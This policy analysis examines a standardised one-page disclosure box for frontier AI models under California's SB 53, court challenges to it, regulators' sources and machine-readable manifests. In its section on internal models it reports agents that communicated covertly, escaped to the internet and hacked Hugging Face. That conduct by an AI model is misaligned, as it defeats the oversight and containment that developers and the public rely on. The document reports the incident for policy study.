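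Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026, but noted that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility was not enough, because a company that wants a law suspended early must generally show that it is likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* therefore warns against reading the decision as approval of the law. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

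### How each row might fare

These estimates apply the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to an AI box. Other courts could disagree, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a disclosure law for AI models.

| Row | Closest comparison | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Version, release date, price | A card's rates and fees | Very good |
| Right and wrong answers on a named test | A company's own emissions | Good |
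| Result of a cyber or virology test, with its conditions | A company's own emissions | Fairly good |
| Summary of training data | AB 2013 | Unclear until the xAI appeal is decided |
| Grade the developer has already given its model | A fact about the company's own decision | Fairly good |
| Predicted chance of a catastrophe | Climate-related financial risk | Poor |
| How the developer defines hate speech or disinformation | The social media reports in *X Corp.* | Poor |
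| Behaviour of products that other companies build on the model | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Poor, if the original developer has to report it |

Developers could object even to the test results. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit blocked a cancer warning that California required for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators did not share the view behind it. A developer might similarly argue that a benchmark with faulty questions misrepresents its model, or that a score on a virology test implies a danger that experts dispute. California could best reply that the row reports the result of a named test, which readers can interpret for themselves. The wording "answered 61% of virology questions correctly" is easier to defend than "can help build a biological weapon".

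SB 53's required summaries of catastrophic risk assessments fall somewhere between fact and prediction. Like the climate risk reports, the assessments concern future risks. But those risks come from the developer's own product, and the developer is describing an assessment under its own framework. A court would probably be more lenient toward the requirement if it saw the summaries as product safety information than if it saw them as a contribution to the debate about AI.

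The size of the box could also affect whether a court upholds it. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit blocked a San Francisco rule requiring health warnings to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, partly because the evidence suggested that a smaller warning might be enough. A one-page box behind a clear link should be easier to justify than a table that covers the screen whenever someone opens an app.

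Government testers can avoid much of this argument by publishing results under their own name, as the UK institute did for its practice network, because the developer then does not have to say anything. They would still need access to the model. To test a version with its safeguards off, they would need the developer's help or a law that compels it.

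## What regulators could do with a one-page box

A summary box could help officials decide whether it is worth the effort to test a model or demand documents about it. It would be less helpful for the harder judgements that follow, such as whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

Regulators could most easily use a one-page box to check whether a law applies, because that usually depends on numbers the developer already knows. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint for a federal law, uses a computing threshold similar to the one in California's SB 53 but replaces the $500 million revenue test for large developers with $100 million of spending on training in the past year. A start-up that spent $150 million training a model above the computing threshold but had only $40 million in revenue would have every duty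 under the blueprint but only the lighter ones under SB 53. An official could work this out in a minute from a page listing the start-up's training compute, training spending and revenue.

ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect guide, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. ARI wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. Officials would then need test results just to know whether the law applied, and test results are the hardest rows of the box to fill in.

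A box that covers a single model may also have the wrong subject. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the model, the software around it and the available computing power.

The blueprint separates two checks on a developer's safeguards. An examiner can compare what the developer does with its published safety framework, which is mostly technical work. Somebody must also judge whether the framework is strict enough, and ARI would never let the government delegate that decision. A one-page box could report the outcome of either check, but the people who make the decision need the evidence. Similarly, bank examiners can compare the Schumer box with the contract, but they judge whether a bank is sound from its internal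 records. ARI would model part of its oversight on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

### What officials receive now

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year.

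An incident report is already close to a form. The developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies as an incident, describes it briefly in plain language and states whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials still have to decide which reports to follow up first.

The European Union's AI Office receives more detail. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice generally send it a confidential report by the time they release a model powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. They must justify the decision to release, explain what safety margin they left and describe what would invalidate their reasoning. They also include sample questions and answers from their tests.

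In the United States, federal officials rely more on agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to test their models for national security risks. An executive order in June created the first federal review framework for frontier models (Liu, 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*). In October, the White House and some leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees it as a path towards self-regulation.

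ARI complained in its August blueprint that the administration was regularly blocking releases without specifying its criteria. A standard one-page summary from developers would not solve that problem, because outsiders still would not know which results led the government to object.

The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the agency had confirmed it was investigating both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (Axios, 2026) reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. No summary could replace this evidence, since investigators want internal documents partly to see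 whether they contradict what the company published.

| What officials can get | Could a page replace it? | What the page could list |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in SB 53's release reports, such as languages and intended uses | Mostly | The facts themselves |
| California's summaries of risk from internal use | No | The date of the latest summary |
| Incident reports | No, though a standard form would help | The number of past incidents, where this is safe to publish |
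| Confidential reports to the EU's AI Office | No | The date and the model version |
| Government tests before release | No | The tester, the conditions and the main result |
| Documents and testimony under an FTC subpoena | No | The public claims that the FTC might check |

Used as an index, the page would mainly save regulators time. An official who saw that a developer's last report, filed in August, covered a version it had since replaced would know to ask for a report on the current version.

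### One form for three states

Illinois has now enacted its frontier AI law, so three states could use such an index. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three laws as nearly identical, so one page could probably serve all three. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

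California's attorney general, however, cannot order developers to use a common page. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators amended the bill to remove the attorney general's power to write detailed rules. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the Legislature recommended changes. The Federal Reserve Board could redesign the Schumer box by regulation, but California would probably need a new law to set the page's rows and units.

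The state still has many choices to make under the existing law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, argues that making rules too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting too long leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later rules. After finishing their work on the study, three contributors moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

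Ziosi and colleagues identify several open choices, including which companies to cover, how to rank incident reports by urgency and how detailed a developer's safety framework must be. The level of detail would directly affect a box. If a developer promised only "appropriate testing" in its framework, an official would learn almost nothing from a row confirming that the developer had followed it.

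The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which compares the three state laws, supports compulsory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same reasoning supports letting an agency update the rows of a box. A disclosure form may also be easier to pass than stronger rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank study of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had won little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

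California's governor now wants to go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November for state-set standards, mandatory independent testing and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and SB 53 left that requirement out.

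A one-page box would be little use for such an emergency order, because officials would need to know what the model was doing at that moment. Under ARI's version of this power, a federal order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which a box published at release could hardly provide.

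### Sorting, tracking and checking claims

Officials cannot examine everything in depth. METR's assessment of one question at Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's work. If an agency had ten examiners who each worked 46 weeks a year, it could complete about

10 × 46 ÷ 28 ≈ 16 reviews of that size.

ARI's blueprint has five areas of risk: mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that escape human control. One review per area at each of five developers would make 25 reviews, without counting new versions. The agency would have to choose among them, and comparable rows in the box would help. For example, it might review a model that broke into a practice network in 12 of 12 runs before one that failed every time.

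Sorting has limited benefit while there are only a handful of frontier developers, because a specialist can read five system cards. It would be more useful under H.R. 8094, which also covers smaller but widely used models.

A series of dated pages could reveal a decline that a single page would hide. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its classifiers off, at one point refused only 2.1% of requests for help with evading DNA checks. If the previous version's page had shown a much higher figure for the same test, an official would have noticed the fall without understanding the test in detail. Developers would have to be unable to edit the archived pages, because OpenAI edited its launch figures for GPT-6 Astra.

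Dated pages would also give investigators specific claims to check against a company's records. To prove deception, the FTC generally has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), H.R. 8094 would make companies tell customers and the FTC whether they collect user data when people use a model. The case would be fairly simple if a company entered "no" but its records showed that it kept the conversations, and much harder if the company had only promised to take privacy seriously.

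### A format that software can read

With entries in a standard file, officials would not have to copy figures from web pages. *Position* proposes an "AI risk manifest" in JSON or YAML, two common ways of writing labelled data as plain text. Each manifest would have a version number and cover three subjects:

- Bias: at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people.
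- Energy: the energy the model uses to answer, with the task, hardware and method of measurement, plus the energy used in the final training run.
- Training data: the sources, the regions they come from and any licence restrictions.

Some companies train a small model on the output of a larger one, which makes the small model look as if it took few resources to produce. The small model's manifest would therefore have to link to the larger model's manifest and energy figures.

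These subjects leave out much of what a safety regulator would want to know about, such as dangerous abilities. The fairness measures are also better suited to loan-approval software than to a chatbot that answers open questions. *Position* accepts that no single definition of fairness is always right and proposes that developers document their choice. Two developers could then choose different measures, as the makers of sepsis tools could, and software would be able to read both files, but the files would not be comparable.

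The same kind of file could hold better rows. This invented example uses the count of right and wrong answers from earlier:

```
model_version: Example-4, 12 November 2026
test: factual questions, edition 1.1
effort_setting: standard
questions: 1000
right: 600
wrong: 236
declined: 164
tester: Example Laboratory
paid_by: agency fee
```

A program could confirm that the answers add up to 1,000 and flag a blank row or a new model version with the old version's results. California is creating a register of AI auditors, so the program could also check whether an auditor named in the file is on it. None of these checks would show whether the laboratory had counted correctly.

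*Position* bases its plan for spreading the format on the software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program. That list became a de facto requirement in the United States through an executive order and government purchasing rules. An AI file could spread the same way, without a general disclosure law, if agencies refused to buy models that lacked one. But this would cover only the models that developers want to sell to the government.

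### Models that stay inside the company

A public box would not cover a model that the public cannot use. Yet developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, according to Lawfare's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of a group of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

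SB 53's incident reports might not cover a similar case. Most of the reporting categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If nobody was hurt, a developer could argue it had nothing to report. Newsom's November recommendations would expand incident reporting, and Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

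The public learns a little about internal models from developers' safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the frameworks must describe how developers protect their unreleased models' weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy.

Companies also use internal models to build their successors. In October 2026, ARI proposed that they disclose how. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that the proposal would tell the federal government more about AI's role in developing new models while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes its relationship with developers.

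ARI's August blueprint describes one way to organise such a duty. Each developer would file a confidential quarterly report with figures that an auditor could check and a description of how far people still oversee the automated work. It would also report any material change within four business days. Without that deadline, a company that automated most of its research the day after a filing could wait about 90 days to disclose it. The government would publish combined figures once a year, so the public could see the overall trend but not any one company's position.

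A short fixed form would suit these filings well, because the same few companies would fill in the same rows each quarter for expert readers. One row might give the share of code changes that no person reviewed. The public page could at least show whether the developer uses a more capable model internally and when it last reported on it to officials, since this would reveal little to competitors.

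### When a page takes the place of an inquiry

A completed form can make officials feel that someone has already done the checking. This risk is greatest in agencies with few technical staff, which are also the ones that would most welcome a short page. A law could reduce the risk by stating that filing the page is not approval and does not limit officials' power to demand more information.

Using the box to decide which models to examine first could also reward developers that disclose less. An agency that ignored blank rows would spend its time on the companies that had disclosed the most test results, so a blank row should move a model up the list. If developers learned which result triggered an examination, some would aim to score just below it, as food makers do with the limits for warning labels.

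Random examinations would make this less attractive. Suppose that an agency ranks 20 models as low priority and examines two of them at random each quarter. A given model has a 10% chance of selection each time, so its chance of at least one examination in a year is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

A developer might still take that chance, but it could not count on a harmless-looking page to keep examiners away.

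### A page, a system card and a confidential file

Most of the material for layered disclosure already exists in system cards and confidential reports to officials. ARI's blueprint would add a public catalogue of every developer's safety framework. But there is no common page on top, and a reader often cannot trace a headline figure to the evidence behind it. The UK institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra could appear at three levels:

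| Layer | Main readers | What it could contain about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Public page | Buyers, journalists and officials deciding what to read next | 12 of 12 runs succeeded, with safeguards off and no defenders. Tester and date |
| System card | Researchers, auditors and security managers | The design of the network, the time and cost of each run, and the effort to draw out the model's abilities |
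| Confidential file | Authorised officials | The weaknesses the model used, full records of the runs and any results withheld from the public |

Each row would need to cite the relevant part of the system card and, if there is one, the confidential file. Officials could then see how much the summary had left out. For Anthropic's "less than a factor of two", for example, they could check how close the private estimate was to two.

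At present, each state would hold its own confidential files. Lawfare suggests that states could share them through an existing platform for financial regulation. New York would be a natural state to start with because its AI office is inside its Department of Financial Services. With shared files, a state with nobody who can judge a virology test could consult a state that has such an expert.

A shared collection would also be a more valuable target for thieves. It may be safer for the developer to keep the most dangerous records, such as detailed biology results, and let officials read them on its premises. The confidential file would then contain only a list of those records, so that officials knew what to request.
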